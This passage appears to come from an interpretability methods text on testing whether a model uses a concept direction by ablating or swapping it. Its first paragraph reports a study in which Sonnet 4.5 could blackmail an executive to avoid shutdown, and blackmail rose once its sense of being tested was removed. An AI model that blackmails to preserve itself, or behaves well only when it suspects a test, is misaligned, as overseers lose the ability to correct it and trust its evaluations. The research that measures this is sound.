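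If removing a direction changes the answer much more than removing a random direction of equal size, the model depended on that direction. Related concepts make a good second control, since their directions overlap. Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in six staged scenarios where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. When they removed the directions of about thirty tokens such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the share of runs in which the model said the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Recognising the test was therefore probably one reason the model behaved well, but it can't have been the only one, because the model still didn't attempt blackmail in 93% of the runs.

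A swap that produces the predicted answer is the strongest of these results, since damaging the hidden state would rarely be enough to change the answer from 8 to 6. This result supports the claim that the model reads this concept from this direction to answer this question, at the layers and positions where the researcher made the swap. It doesn't establish that the model has no other copy of the concept, or that it reads the same direction in other tasks.

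We can conclude much less from a failed intervention than from a successful one. The concept may have been too weak to swap, the direction slightly wrong, or the intervention strength too low. Doubling the strength produced 25 additional successes, which suggests that it was sometimes too low. The model may also undo the change. When Mazaheri copied another passage's language into the last token at layer 33, no trace of it remained by layers 46 to 51. About half of the effect survived with copying at layer 36, and nearly all of it from layer 39 onwards. Mazaheri suspects that later layers read the original language from the passage again, but hasn't tested this by hiding the passage from them.

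If changing the hidden state along a concept's direction doesn't alter the model's answer, that failure is informative if the same change, at the same layers and strength, alters the answer to another question about the same text. The concept should also be equally strong in both cases before the change. A researcher can then say that the task doesn't depend on that direction at those positions. To claim that the model doesn't use the concept at all, the researcher would have to rule out every other direction and position from which later layers could recover it.
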